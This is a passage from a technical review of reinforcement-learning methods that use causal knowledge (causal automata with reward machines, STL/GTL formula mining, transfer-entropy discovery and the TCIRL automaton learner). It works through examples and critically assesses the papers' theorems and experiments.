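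The worst-case value matters when the reward machine can subtract reward. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 for knocking over the flower pot. After the soda, the best case is still 0, because the agent could stand still, but the worst case is now −1. The episode therefore continues, and the agent has to knock over the pot to learn about the penalty.

Unlike Paliwal and colleagues' algorithm, this one never gives a reward early. The farmer still has to wait for the tree, and the pedestrian for the light. This avoids the footbridge error, but it also means the method can shorten only episodes in which the agent has no more reward to gain or lose.

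### Why the optimal policy stays the same

The convergence theorem of Corazza and colleagues applies if the diagram holds for the environment. In that case their algorithm converges to an optimal policy for the original task. Their proof follows the three changes that the algorithm makes to the reward machine:

- Pairing the machine with the causal automaton gives the agent extra memory. The original rewards don't depend on that memory, so the optimal table entries are the same for every causal state.
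- The penalty m applies only to transitions that no run can make, so the agent never receives it.
- In each new terminal state, the value of any policy lies between the worst case and the best case. Both are 0, so every policy is worth exactly 0 from there, and stopping loses nothing.

After these changes, the algorithm runs ordinary QRM, which converges to an optimal policy when it uses tables.

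### Seven small worlds

Both groups compared their method with QRM on the same task without the diagram.

| Paper | Task | Grid | What the diagram adds | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paliwal and colleagues | Take a key and leave by the matching exit | 17 × 9 | No exit 2 after key 2 | 10 | About 1.5 times faster |
| Paliwal and colleagues | Collect two keys, then leave | 25 × 25 | No key 1 after key 2 | 10 | About 3 times faster |
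| Paliwal and colleagues | Cross the road | Size not given | The light will come on | 10 | Faster on average |
| Corazza and colleagues | Bring coffee or soda to the office | 5 × 5 | No office after the soda | 20 | Significantly fewer steps |
| Corazza and colleagues | Open two doors | 3 × 3 | No door B after door A | 20 | Significantly fewer steps |
| Corazza and colleagues | Open four doors | 6 × 6 | No other door after door D | 20 | Faster, with much higher reward |
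| Corazza and colleagues | Take a key and leave by the matching exit | 17 × 9 | No exit 1 after door b, no exit 2 after key 2 | 20 | Faster, with higher reward |

The factors of 1.5 and 3 come from averaged reward curves, and Paliwal and colleagues don't define when a curve counts as converged. They designed the larger grid to show the effect of having more causally rejecting pairs. But it also has 625 cells instead of 153 and a longer task, so the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the difference.

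The four-door task shows how a causal diagram can shorten exploration. A machine that tracks which doors are open needs 2⁴ = 16 states. Opening door D leaves any other closed door shut for good, so the agent has to open it last. Eight of the sixteen states have door D open, and in seven of those at least one other door is still shut. Without the diagram, an agent in one of these seven states wanders until the episode ends. Under the theorem, both learners have the same optimum, so the higher reward in this task must mean that the learner with the diagram was closer to it.

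These results support the claim about speed, at least for tables, small grids and diagrams written by people who knew where the traps were. If the gain comes from ending hopeless episodes early, a shorter maximum episode length might achieve part of it without causal knowledge, but neither paper tests this.

Corazza and colleagues use a simpler version with several agents. Their machines give a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, so the worst case is always 0 and an episode can end wherever the best case is 0. They measured how many steps the agents needed to complete the task. Over 50 runs of the task with the leaking pipe and the generator, the diagram helped even when a single controller ran both agents. Training the agents separately took an order of magnitude fewer steps to converge, but part of that gain comes from splitting the task, which leaves each agent far fewer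 situations to explore.

Two further tasks gave similar results. In the first, again with 50 runs, two agents deal with a laboratory accident that is equally likely to be a fire or a radioactive spill, and each agent can detect only one of these. In the second, three agents must press buttons in the right order. Separate training succeeded on this task over 10 runs, while the single controller had not converged after a million steps in either of its two runs.

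### After the fatal step

Yi Ren's explanation of the programme, in which the robot rules out room B from the start, doesn't match either algorithm. In both, the agent acts, the automata read the label, and then the episode ends, by which time the robot is already in room B. The automata contain no information about which movement will produce which event, so they can't keep the robot from entering. Preventing that requires a component that checks actions beforehand, such as a shield.

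The robot also doesn't learn to avoid room B from one visit. The table entry for entering the room starts at 0, and an episode that ends with a reward of 0 leaves it at 0. The robot begins to prefer room A only after it has earned a reward for the coffee. Even then, ε-greedy exploration sometimes sends it into room B. The convergence proof relies on this exploration because it requires the agent to visit every reachable state infinitely often.

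Stopping early can still prevent harm further along the route. For example, an episode that ends at the soda never reaches the flower pot. A simulator then resets the agent to its starting point for the next episode, but a real robot would still be behind a one-way door, and somebody would have to fetch it.

Stopping episodes early could make the agent fall into traps, and need rescuing, more often. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and an untrained agent falls into a trap after about 50. Without the diagram, it stays stuck for the other 950 steps, so it falls once per 1,000 steps. With the diagram, a new episode starts straight after each fall, so it falls about 20 times in the same 1,000 steps. An agent could therefore need only a third of the training steps and still fall into the trap more times before learning the task than it would without the diagram.

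To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to count how often agents get stuck or knock something over during training. Neither Paliwal and colleagues nor Corazza and colleagues report this. Readers can't work it out from the reward curves either, because an episode with no reward may have ended in a trap or run out of time.

The theorem guarantees an optimal policy for the original rewards, so in the limit the agent is no safer than one trained without the diagram. If the rewards favor a harmful action, the diagram doesn't change that. In the four-door task, the diagram includes the fact that door D is a trap, and every successful run has to include door B before door D. But an attempt to open door B fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to door D instead, so even the optimal policy lands in the trap too early in 10% of runs.

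The diagram may well help when training is limited. An agent that learns faster will behave better after 10,000 steps, and if avoiding traps is part of earning the reward, it will also fall into fewer of them. This advantage shrinks as the slower agent catches up.

### When the diagram is false

Everything so far assumes that the causal diagram is correct, and Paliwal and colleagues explicitly treat theirs as ground truth. Suppose the farmer's diagram is wrong about both choices. In reality, a planted seed produces a tree only half the time, and a farmer who sells the seed finds an affordable tree 80% of the time.

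The algorithm of Paliwal and colleagues still gives a reward of 1 for every planting and 0 for every sale. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for planting rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, while the entry for selling stays at 0. Ignoring discounting, the true values are 0.5 for planting and 0.8 for selling. The farmer therefore learns to plant every time and gets a tree in about 50 runs out of 100, whereas selling would have produced one in about 80.

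More training can't correct this, because each episode ends at the planting or the sale, before the year in which the seed fails or the farmer finds a cheap tree. The training record shows a reward of 1 for every planting, so the farmer appears to succeed every time. Ordinary QRM, which has no causal knowledge, would have continued the episodes and learned that selling is better.

The same false diagram produces a different error in the 2024 method. (The planting arrow doesn't meet that method's requirements, because a run can stop before the tree is due, but a designer could overlook this.) The best case after planting is 1, so the episode continues. If no tree grows, the causal automaton enters "broken" and the agent receives m, which is again −3. Planting is then worth at most

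0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1

and possibly less, since the penalty repeats at every further step in "broken". Selling still ends the episode with 0. The farmer now prefers selling to planting, which happens to be right, but selling looks no better than doing nothing. And because training always stopped at the sale, the farmer has never practised buying a tree.

This error at least shows up in the training log, because a true diagram never triggers the penalty and a single −3 therefore proves that the diagram is false. In the pseudocode of Paliwal and colleagues, a false diagram produces no such signal. When the causal automaton is in "broken", no continuation fits the diagram, so the pair trivially meets the definitions of both causally accepting and causally rejecting. The algorithm first sets the reward to 1 and then overwrites it with 0. For example, if the only arrow is the soda rule but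 there is a hole in the wall between the soda and the office, an agent that walks through the hole and delivers the soda has finished the task but receives the reward for failure, 0.

With both arrows in the diagram, the agent would miss the hole under either method, because every episode would end at the soda. It would keep fetching coffee for an average reward of 0.91, although the soda now brings 1. The loss would be small but permanent, and it could easily happen when a designer moves a task to a new building and keeps the old diagram.

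Published diagrams can also contain errors. In the 17 × 9 office of Corazza and colleagues (2024), one arrow runs from door c to XXXX k₂, which means that the agent picks up key 2 exactly four steps after passing the door. This is false if an exploring agent takes longer to reach the key. The mistake probably did no harm, because both values are already 0 once the agent has passed door b, which comes earlier on that route.

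The 2024 paper includes a robustness test. Corazza and colleagues note that it would be useful for an algorithm to withstand mistakes, imprecision and even malicious input, and they suggest that theirs can withstand useless or redundant knowledge. They added a causal automaton with no rejecting sink state, which made the state space five times larger, and the agent learned the coffee-or-soda task as quickly as before. This is to be expected, since the extra automaton never changes a reward or ends an episode, and QRM updates all the machine states from each real step. The test shows that redundant knowledge does little damage, but none of these experiments included false knowledge.

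False knowledge could do more serious damage in the generator task. Powering up the generator before the pipe is closed puts the team in an unsafe state. Suppose the first agent unlocks the door, the second powers up the generator, and the first then closes the pipe. Each agent completes its part and earns its reward, although the team has failed. Normally this mismatch would rule out training the agents separately. Corazza and colleagues allow separate training because, according to the diagram, a one-way ramp keeps the first agent from returning to the pipe after unlocking the door. If the agent can in fact climb the ramp, the guarantee no longer holds, and the generator can start up in a flooded room even when both agents have learned their parts perfectly.

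A designer could catch many such errors by running a few more episodes after the point where the algorithm would stop. If a farmer who sells the seed can actually buy a tree 80% of the time, five extra attempts to buy one would all agree with the diagram only about 0.03% of the time. Five plantings would all succeed about 3% of the time. In their 2026 work, Corazza and colleagues no longer supply the causal automaton in advance, and their algorithm revises the automaton when an episode contradicts it.

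## Mining timed cause-and-effect formulas from experience

A designer may know roughly what causes what but not the numbers. A doctor, for example, may know that a drug lowers fevers but not how many days a patient has to take it. Partovi Aria and Xu built two algorithms that look for such numbers while the agent trains. STL-CIRL (2025) searches for formulas in signal temporal logic, and GTL-CIRL (January 2026) extends the search to networks of connected parts. Baharisangari and colleagues search recorded data without an agent.

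### A template with blanks

Suppose an agent controls an oven and has to learn to bake bread. The designer suspects that the oven must stay hot for the first part of the baking, but doesn't know how hot or for how long. In the notation of STL-CIRL, this suspicion is

do(G[0,w](oven ≥ c)) ⇝ F[30,40](core ≥ 95)

The template means that if the agent forces the oven to stay at c degrees or more for the first w minutes, the middle of the loaf reaches 95 degrees at some point between minutes 30 and 40. The search fills in c and w, and the designer supplies the rest, including the guess that oven temperature matters.

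Deng, Eshima and colleagues (2023) introduced the notation in *Causal Signal Temporal Logic for the Environmental Control and Life Support System* to help people troubleshoot faults in places such as deep-space habitats. As Partovi Aria and Xu present it, a cause must be both sufficient and necessary. The effect must follow every intervention that makes the cause formula true, and it must never occur unless someone has brought the cause about.

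This is a demanding requirement because intervening on a formula is less definite than intervening on a variable. Pearl's do operator sets a variable to one value, but countless temperature curves satisfy the formula "at least 200 degrees for 20 minutes", including one where the oven goes off at minute 21 and the loaf stays raw. The definition covers all of these curves, while the algorithm tries only some.

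### From a failed run to a new formula

The agent learns by Q-learning, with a reward based on robustness. For a goal of the form "eventually", the reward is e^(βρ), where ρ is the robustness and β is a scaling factor. For example, suppose the target is 95 degrees, β is 1, and temperature margins are measured in units of ten degrees. A loaf that reaches 98 degrees has a robustness of 0.3 and gets a reward of 1.35, while one that reaches only 85 has a robustness of −1 and gets 0.37. Because the reward rises with robustness even below the target, a loaf that just misses it gets more than a much colder one. For a goal of the form "always", the reward is −e^(−βρ), a penalty that grows quickly as the margin shrinks.

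When the effect fails, the algorithm stores the run as a counterexample. It then copies the stored runs, changes variables in the copies so that the cause formula becomes true or false, and works out what would have happened to the loaf. It scores the current cause formula on these copies, picks new values for the blanks and starts another episode.

A separate procedure produces more counterexamples by nudging each state variable slightly up and down at the point of failure and simulating what follows. Partovi Aria and Xu explain in the 2026 paper that they keep the runs in which the cause holds but the effect fails, since these contain the most information about where the formula is wrong.

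### Scoring four loaves

The pseudocode calculates three scores from the altered runs:

- Sufficiency (S) is the mean robustness of the effect over the runs in which the cause holds.
- Necessity (N) is e^(−mean), where the mean is the robustness of the effect over the runs in which the cause fails. It is high if loaves stay raw without the heat.
- Existence (E) is e^(−mean), where the mean is the robustness of the cause over all the runs. It is low if the cause holds by a wide margin.

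The search looks for the formula with the highest J = −E + λ_S S + λ_N N, where the designer chooses the weights λ_S and λ_N.

In an example with four stored runs, A to D, all with raw loaves, w is 20 minutes. The algorithm makes the oven hotter in A and B and cooler in C and D.

| Altered run | Lowest oven temperature, minutes 0–20 | Highest core temperature, minutes 30–40 | Cause robustness if c = 200 | Cause robustness if c = 185 | Effect robustness |
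|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 98 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 210 | 96 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 180 | 85 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 190 | 89 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

With c = 200, the cause holds in A and B, so S is the mean of 0.3 and 0.1. With c = 185, it also holds in D, where the loaf stayed raw. If both weights are 1, the scores are as follows.

| Score | c = 200 | c = 185 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.20 | −0.07 |
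| N | 2.23 | 2.72 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| J | 1.43 | 2.43 |

The search would choose 185 degrees, although run D shows that 190 isn't enough. Lowering the threshold makes the cause easier to satisfy, which improves E more than the raw loaf worsens S.

The definitions elsewhere in the same paper give the opposite result. There, N is minus the mean, which is 0.8 for 200 degrees and 1.0 for 185. E compares each run's cause robustness with that of a reference run. Lowering c raises both by the same amount, so E stays the same. J is then 1.00 − E for 200 degrees and 0.93 − E for 185, so 200 degrees scores higher. It also scores higher under the pseudocode if the weight on sufficiency is 5 instead of 1. Neither paper reports the weights or explains why the two versions differ.

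The necessity score has another problem, which is that the algorithm takes its runs from the failures. Suppose the template also requires a blue baking tin. If the algorithm takes a run with a raw loaf and swaps the blue tin for a red one, the cause formula becomes false, the loaf is still raw, and the tin appears necessary. Swapping the tin in a successful run would show that its colour is irrelevant. (The pseudocode checks for failure at every step, so the stored runs may include the beginnings of some that later succeed.)

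### Choosing the next candidate

Scoring a candidate requires many simulated runs, so the algorithm can't try every temperature. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the scores of untried candidates from those already tested. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The similarity of two candidates x and x′ is

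k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

With a length scale l of 10 degrees, thresholds of 200 and 190 have a similarity of 0.61, so we can learn a good deal about one threshold's score from the other's. For 200 and 170, the similarity is only 0.01.

The algorithm next tries the candidate with the highest total of predicted J plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a J of 1.4 for one threshold, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 1.0 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.5. If the bonus is twice the uncertainty, the totals are 1.6 and 2.0, so the algorithm tries the second.

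Partovi Aria and Xu give a theorem that J approaches its maximum as the number of episodes grows. They describe this as convergence to an optimal explanation of the environment, but the theorem concerns only J. If J is highest at 185 degrees, the search converges to 185 degrees, even if a different value explains the environment better. The theorem also relies on standard bounds for maximising a fixed function, whereas here every new failure can change the scores.

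### Baking the same loaf twice

A past event can't be rerun under different conditions, so the algorithm needs some way to compute what would have happened. According to the introduction to the 2025 paper, Gaussian processes simulate alternative scenarios, but in the algorithms the Gaussian process only predicts formula scores. A function called SimulateTrajectory produces the runs, and the paper doesn't explain how it works.

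If this function is the simulator in which the agent trains, its programmers have already written the causes into it. The search can still be useful, because a large simulator may be too complicated to read. If the function is a model learned from records, its mistakes carry over into the formula. For example, if bakers used hotter ovens for bigger loaves, a model that ignores size could wrongly predict that heat slows baking.

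Random events are a further difficulty. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026), a generator of artificial time series for testing causal methods, reuses the original run's random events for a counterfactual and draws new ones for an intervention. Partovi Aria and Xu call their altered runs counterfactual but don't specify which random events they use. If the events are new, a loaf might bake properly because nobody opened the kitchen door this time, rather than because of the alteration.

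Counterexamples are also expensive outside a simulator. According to the 2025 paper, failed interventions in gene therapy can be costly, but its method needs some to learn from before it can reduce the number of later failures.

### Adding the neighbours

GTL-CIRL uses graph temporal logic, which describes networks that change over time. Its new operator is true of a node if at least N of its neighbours satisfy a given formula, and it can also restrict which connections count. A designer can therefore write "at least one connected cell has gene 1 active" without listing the cells. The three scores and the search stay the same.

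Partovi Aria and Xu test it on a simulated network of cells with four genes each. The cause formula for this task has three parts:

- From step 0 to step 10, genes 1, 2 and 4 of a cell are mutated and gene 3 is normal.
- At least one connected cell has gene 1, 2 or 4 active.
- The agent resets gene 1 between steps 0 and 3, gene 2 between steps 3 and 6, and gene 4 between steps 6 and 9.

The effect is that disease progression reaches zero at some point between steps 12 and 15.

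Taken literally, this formula seems to contradict itself. If resetting gene 1 takes effect immediately, the gene is normal by step 3 and can't stay mutated until step 10. No run could then satisfy the cause, so no intervention could bring it about. The 2025 version, for a single set of genes, avoids this by using the mutations only as a condition for starting the edits.

### Causes or instructions

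The gene formulas at least have the form of a causal claim, in which the agent edits genes and a disease it can't set directly goes away. The traffic formula is instead a requirement that the controller give a congested junction a green light.

Intervening by sending a hundred extra cars to a junction would turn the light green only if the controller responded to them. If an untrained controller responds one time in ten and a trained one nine times in ten, the formula's sufficiency score would rise during training even though the streets hadn't changed. The formula also fails as a necessary condition, because an ordinary timer turns lights green on empty roads.

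The power-grid formula has the same problem. The experiment uses the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test model of a small grid in which a "bus" is a connection point. The cause is a bus with a voltage below 0.90 and no supplying neighbour at 0.90 or more. The effect is generation within one to five steps. Partovi Aria and Xu explain that such buses "require generation increases", which is an instruction to the controller, since the agent sets the generators' output.

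A causal fact about the grid would instead describe how an action affects the voltage, for example that raising output at a nearby generator brings it back above 0.90 within five steps. The instruction alone gives no reason to expect that following it will help, but an engineer could use the causal fact to judge whether it would.

### What the curves measure

Both papers compare their method with standard Q-learning, which has no causal or temporal-logic component, and with counterfactual reinforcement learning, which also considers rewards from imagined situations. The 2025 version of the counterfactual baseline gives these rewards less weight the more the imagined situation differs from the real one.

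| Experiment | Method | What the agent controls | What the curves show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four genes on a 5 × 5 grid | STL-CIRL | Its own movement and gene edits | Cumulative reward over about 17,500 episodes |
| Nine road junctions | STL-CIRL | Traffic lights | Reward over about 3,000 episodes |
| Network of cells | GTL-CIRL | Gene edits | Success rate |
| IEEE 14-bus grid | GTL-CIRL | Generator output and cutting off customers | Success rate |

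Partovi Aria and Xu report that their method does best in all four. Neither paper states how many training runs produced the curves or how much the runs varied.

These experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from the causal formula. The standard learner receives only the environment's rewards, whereas the new methods also use robustness, which gives the agent credit for near misses. A fairer baseline would use the robustness reward with a fixed formula and no mining. The 2025 paper also doesn't specify which reward its curves plot. If each method's curve shows that method's own reward, their heights aren't comparable. Success rates avoid this problem, although the 2026 paper doesn't define success for the power grid.

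It is also unclear whether the search found the right formulas. The 2025 paper prints the causal formula of its gene environment with letters for the time limits, and the 2026 paper prints a "solution" formula with numbers. Neither paper gives the template the search started from or compares the formula at the end of training with the true one. Corazza and colleagues, whose 2026 gene-therapy task was inspired by the 2025 paper's, do check that their algorithm recovers the correct automaton. They also point out that the state in the STL-CIRL environments already records the variables that make up the cause, such as which genes are mutated.

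The traffic agent is supposed to respect safety constraints and the power agent to avoid blackouts, but neither paper reports how often they failed to do so, during training or afterwards. The traffic formula doesn't rule out green lights for two crossing streams of cars. Neither paper tests the formulas on people.

### Causal arrows from recordings

Baharisangari and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a simulator. It cuts recordings into time intervals and keeps those in which two variables are strongly correlated. For each variable and interval, it then looks for an STL formula that separates desired runs, such as those in which a fever ends, from undesired ones. Evaluating each formula over time produces a new series of true and false values.

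Next, the algorithm calculates the transfer entropy between pairs of formulas for different variables and divides it by their joint entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the two are together. It uses only pairs in which the cause is settled strictly before the effect can be, which excludes the ties that Paliwal and colleagues allow. It then adds up the ratios in each direction and draws an arrow in the direction with the larger sum, labelled with the best-scoring pair of formulas.

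They tested this on 18 artificial patient records of 25 time steps each, in which taking a drug for four days in a row ends a fever. The algorithm found G[0,3](takes the drug) → G[5,8](temperature < 101), which has the correct direction and the correct four-day duration. Of three other methods, one also got the direction right, but none found the duration. The algorithm therefore partly recovered a known formula. Neither of the two reinforcement-learning papers reports such a result.

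The second test used 3,000 time steps recorded from a moving car, with four variables: accelerator position, throttle position, engine speed and vehicle speed. The algorithm got five of the six arrows right, while the best of the other methods got three. However, the pseudocode always draws an arrow in one direction or the other between two variables, even if they are unrelated. Flipping a coin for each of the six pairs would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

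The time windows on these arrows are hard to believe. According to one, high engine speed at some point in the first 30 time steps causes the car to exceed a certain speed from step 2,608 to 2,640, a delay that takes up most of the recording. Baharisangari and colleagues acknowledge that finding the true formulas for the car would take more data and experiments.

Even with unlimited data, a recording supports a weaker claim than an intervention. In the barometer example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the air pressure is high or low each hour. The needle shows the pressure one hour later, and a storm follows low pressure after two hours. Past storms don't help to predict the next one, but the needle's latest reading predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy from needle to storm is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no event, and from storm to needle it is 0. If the pressure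 weren't recorded, these values would strongly support drawing an arrow from the needle to the storm.

Baharisangari and colleagues write that their framework doesn't need the usual assumptions of causal discovery, including that there are no hidden common causes, because transfer entropy doesn't consider them. Transfer entropy can be calculated without these assumptions, but *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) explains that interpreting it causally requires the random influences on the two series to be independent, since otherwise they have an unobserved common cause.

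Comparing only two series at a time causes errors even when no variable is hidden. In one example from *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015), X affects Z and Z affects Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is positive although X has no direct effect on Y. In the car, the accelerator could be linked to speed in this way, through the throttle. Another of their examples works like a staircase light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If people flip both switches at random, the transfer entropy from either switch to the light is 0, although the two switches together determine whether it is on. Baharisangari and colleagues mention the limitation of pairwise comparison and suggest causation entropy, which takes a third series into account, as an alternative.

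Thumm and colleagues trained two models of the same size on artificial data, one on data with interventions and one on observations alone. When a visible third variable influenced both the treatment and the outcome, the model trained with interventions predicted the direction of the effect correctly 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the other model. Their benchmark also includes a case with a hidden common cause, in which observations can't determine the effect.

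An agent that explores can identify causes better than someone who only has a recording, because it picks some of its actions at random. If loaves bake more often after it randomly turns up the oven, the size of the loaf can't explain the difference. Exploration helps only with what the agent controls, so it doesn't show whether a barometer the agent can't touch causes anything.

### One line or 323,200 numbers

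Partovi Aria and Xu argue that conventional reinforcement learning is opaque, and that a mined formula gives people an explanation they can read. In the gene task on the grid, a Q-learning table has 323,200 entries, covering 25 positions, 16 combinations of mutations, 101 whole-number levels of disease and eight actions. The formula, by contrast, fits in a few lines, and a geneticist could compare its order of edits with published research. Baharisangari and colleagues suggest that their formulas could serve as building blocks for specifications of how a car behaves.

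The apparent contradiction in the GTL-CIRL gene formula partly supports this argument, because a reader can find it by comparing two time windows. A mistake in a table of 323,200 numbers would be almost impossible to spot by eye.

STL-CIRL returns both a cause formula and a policy, and the agent acts on the policy rather than the formula. Someone who reads that resetting genes 1, 2 and 4 in order ends the disease learns something about the disease, if the formula is true. But the agent might still edit gene 3 along the way, or choose a different sequence that earns more reward.

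## Learning a hidden cause as an automaton

In Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning (TCIRL), a method that Corazza and colleagues presented in September 2026, the agent acts on what it has learned about causes. It searches for an unknown pattern of events that permanently changes how the environment behaves. It stores its current guess as an automaton and chooses every action based on both the environment's state and the automaton's state.

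### A hidden switch

Every episode begins in Phase 1. Once the label sequence satisfies a cause formula φc, the environment moves to Phase 2 and stays there until the episode ends:

P(s′ | history, a) = P₂(s′ | s, a) if the history satisfies φc, and P₁(s′ | s, a) if it doesn't

The agent sees the state s but not the phase. Once the formula is satisfied, it must stay satisfied however the episode continues, so "visit site 1 and later site 2" qualifies but "never visit site 3" does not.

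In the gene-therapy task, the patient's symptom level runs from 0 to 9 and starts at 5. In Phase 1 it rises by one with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four gene sites, and the cause formula is

F(G1 ∧ X F(G2 ∧ X F(G1 ∧ X F G4)))

The agent has to visit sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, after which the symptom level falls by one with the same probability. Site 3 is a decoy. A dose from the medicine cell lowers the symptom level by five at once, but a second dose within nine steps ends the episode. The agent earns 1 − D/9 points per step, where D is the symptom level, so it would earn 100 points in 100 steps if the patient had no symptoms.

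The other task uses a road with three junctions in a row, adapted from an environment that Partovi Aria and Xu used. Exactly one junction has a red light. At each step the agent either holds the red light or advances it to the next junction, and two advances in a row end the episode. The pattern to avoid is an uninterrupted hold, advance, hold, advance, hold, advance. Corazza and colleagues imagine that this steady rhythm makes the road so attractive that navigation software sends the rest of the city's traffic down it.

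In Phase 1, half a car arrives per step on average, and each green light can let through 2.2 cars. In Phase 2, 0.67 cars arrive and each green light lets through only 0.5, so the queues grow. The reward at each step is 1 minus an eighth of the number of cars in the longest queue, which can hold at most eight.

This pattern is more plausibly a causal fact than the traffic formula in STL-CIRL, which was an instruction to the controller. Here the agent controls the lights but not how drivers respond to them.

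### Events that reveal the phase

The agent gets indirect evidence of the phase from markers, events that can happen in only one of the two phases. A rise in symptoms can happen only in Phase 1, and a fall that the medicine doesn't explain can happen only in Phase 2. On the road, two or more cars leaving in one step marks Phase 1, and two or more arriving in one step marks Phase 2.

A marker gives information about the events before it. If two cars arrive at step 7, the first six steps must already have satisfied the cause formula. Corazza and colleagues assume that markers are sound, meaning that they never occur in the wrong phase. They also assume that markers are complete, meaning that for every wrong guess about the phase, some possible episode, possibly a rare one, contains a marker that contradicts the guess.

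The designer has to supply the markers, which requires detailed knowledge of the environment, such as the fact that two cars never leave at once in Phase 2. An earlier algorithm, from *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes* (Abadi and Brafman, 2020), doesn't need such knowledge. It estimates from many samples what tends to happen after each history, groups histories with similar outcomes, and learns an automaton that assigns each history to its group. This requires enough samples to tell two probability distributions apart, whereas in TCIRL a single marker conclusively identifies a history's phase.

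This certainty makes the method brittle. If a faulty sensor reports a spontaneous recovery in Phase 1, the algorithm keeps that episode permanently. The true automaton then contradicts the stored evidence, so the search can never return it. In the experiments, the search stops at ten states, and training ends with an error if no automaton up to that size fits. Corazza and colleagues didn't test false markers.

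### One revision by hand

The first hypothesis is a single-state automaton that rejects every sequence, meaning that nothing triggers Phase 2. Suppose the traffic agent then goes through the following episode.

| Step | Action | Marker | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Hold, advance, hold, advance, hold | None | Nothing |
| 6 | Advance | Two cars leave | The first five actions had not triggered Phase 2 |
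| 7 | Hold | Two cars arrive | The first six actions had triggered Phase 2 |

The hypothesis rejects the first six actions, but the arrivals at step 7 show that it should accept them, so the episode is a counterexample. The algorithm stores the episode and searches for the smallest automaton that fits all the stored evidence.

It uses a SAT solver for this search, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of logical conditions. One variable might stand for "an advance leads from state 1 to state 2", another for "state 3 is accepting", and a third for "after five actions the automaton is in state 2". The conditions require that every state has exactly one successor for each label, that the stored episodes follow these transitions, and that accepting states lead only to accepting states, because the switch is permanent. The automaton must also accept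 or reject each history settled by the markers, in agreement with them. The solver tries automata with one state, then two, and so on until one meets all the conditions.

This example can be solved by hand. The advances come at steps 2, 4 and 6, and only the last may lead to acceptance, so the state before step 6 must differ from the states before steps 2 and 4. Those two must also differ from each other, because otherwise the identical actions that follow them would put the automaton in the same state again before step 6. The automaton therefore needs three rejecting states and one accepting state.

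Four states are enough to fit everything the agent has seen. The simplest solution ignores the holds and counts the advances, so the new hypothesis is that any three advances cause congestion, which is wrong. Five other four-state automata also fit, not counting those that only renumber the states, and the solver may return any of them.

In a later episode the agent plays the sequence hold, hold, advance three times, and at the next step two cars leave. The marker proves that the road is still in Phase 1 despite the three advances. All six of the four-state automata accept those nine actions, so this episode eliminates them, and the next search ends at five states. The correct automaton has seven states: one for the start, one for each of the first five actions of the pattern, and one for the completed pattern.

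The loop comes from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), which used it to learn reward machines. There, an episode is a counterexample if the agent's rewards differ from those the hypothesis predicts. Xu and colleagues point out that finding the smallest consistent machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that SAT solvers still struggle with large problems. With seven states and two labels, there are 7¹⁴ possible transition tables, about 680 billion, although a solver doesn't have to try them one by one.

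Each revision replaces the automaton states that index the Q-table. To preserve learned values, TCIRL copies each new state's values from the old state that matches it on the most stored histories. In gene therapy, this raised the average return over the first 100,000 steps by 15.5 points compared with resetting both the table and the exploration schedule at every revision, but made almost no difference to the final return.

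### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the revisions eventually stop and the last automaton gives the correct phase for every history an unfinished episode can have. The theorem assumes that the environment has the two-phase form, the markers are sound and complete, the rate of random exploration never falls below some fixed positive value, and episodes are long enough to expose any wrong automaton the search might return.

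The proof starts from the fact that the true automaton fits all the evidence. The smallest automaton that fits therefore never has more states than the true one. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, and there are only finitely many automata up to that size, so the revisions must stop. If the last automaton were wrong, some possible episode would contradict it, and an agent that never stops exploring would eventually produce that episode.

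Corazza and colleagues show that the necessary episode length is at most |S| × n², where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. The gene-therapy environment has 25 positions, ten symptom levels and ten levels of harm from the medicine, which makes 2,500 states. With n = 5, the bound is 62,500 steps. The experiments succeeded with episodes of at most 100 steps, so the bound is far higher than necessary here. On a new problem, though, nobody knows n in advance, and a designer who sets a limit below the bound has no proof that it is long enough.

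The second theorem adds the usual conditions on learning rates, under which the agent converges to an optimal policy for the original environment, where "optimal" again refers only to the reward.

### Fifty runs of each method

Corazza and colleagues compared five methods in both environments. The four baselines were Q-learning with the correct automaton from the start, Q-learning without an automaton, and two deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the values with a neural network instead of a table. One DQN saw the last four observations, and the other saw only the current one. They ran each method 50 times for 500,000 steps, with a different random seed each time. Every 1,000 steps, they paused training and let the agent play 50 test episodes without random exploration.

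| Method | Gene therapy: return | Gene therapy: test episodes reaching Phase 2 | Traffic: return | Traffic: test episodes reaching Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | At least 98% in every run | 64.2 | 2.8% |
| Q-learning, correct automaton given | 83.7 | About as many as TCIRL | 64.3 | About as many as TCIRL |
| DQN, four observations | 38.1 | 65.9% | 46.1 | 41.3% |
| Q-learning, no automaton | 32.0 | 42.2% | 21.2 | More than half in every run |
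| DQN, one observation | 10.6 | 1.4% | 29.3 | 88.4% |

Phase 2 represents the cure in the gene therapy task and congestion in the traffic task, so a high share is good in the first and bad in the second.

The two Q-learning baselines differ only in whether the agent can see the automaton. In gene therapy, the difference between 32.0 and 83.7 therefore measures the benefit of remembering the pattern, and TCIRL gets nearly all of that benefit without knowing the pattern beforehand. This comparison is cleaner than those in the STL-CIRL experiments, where the new method also had a more informative reward.

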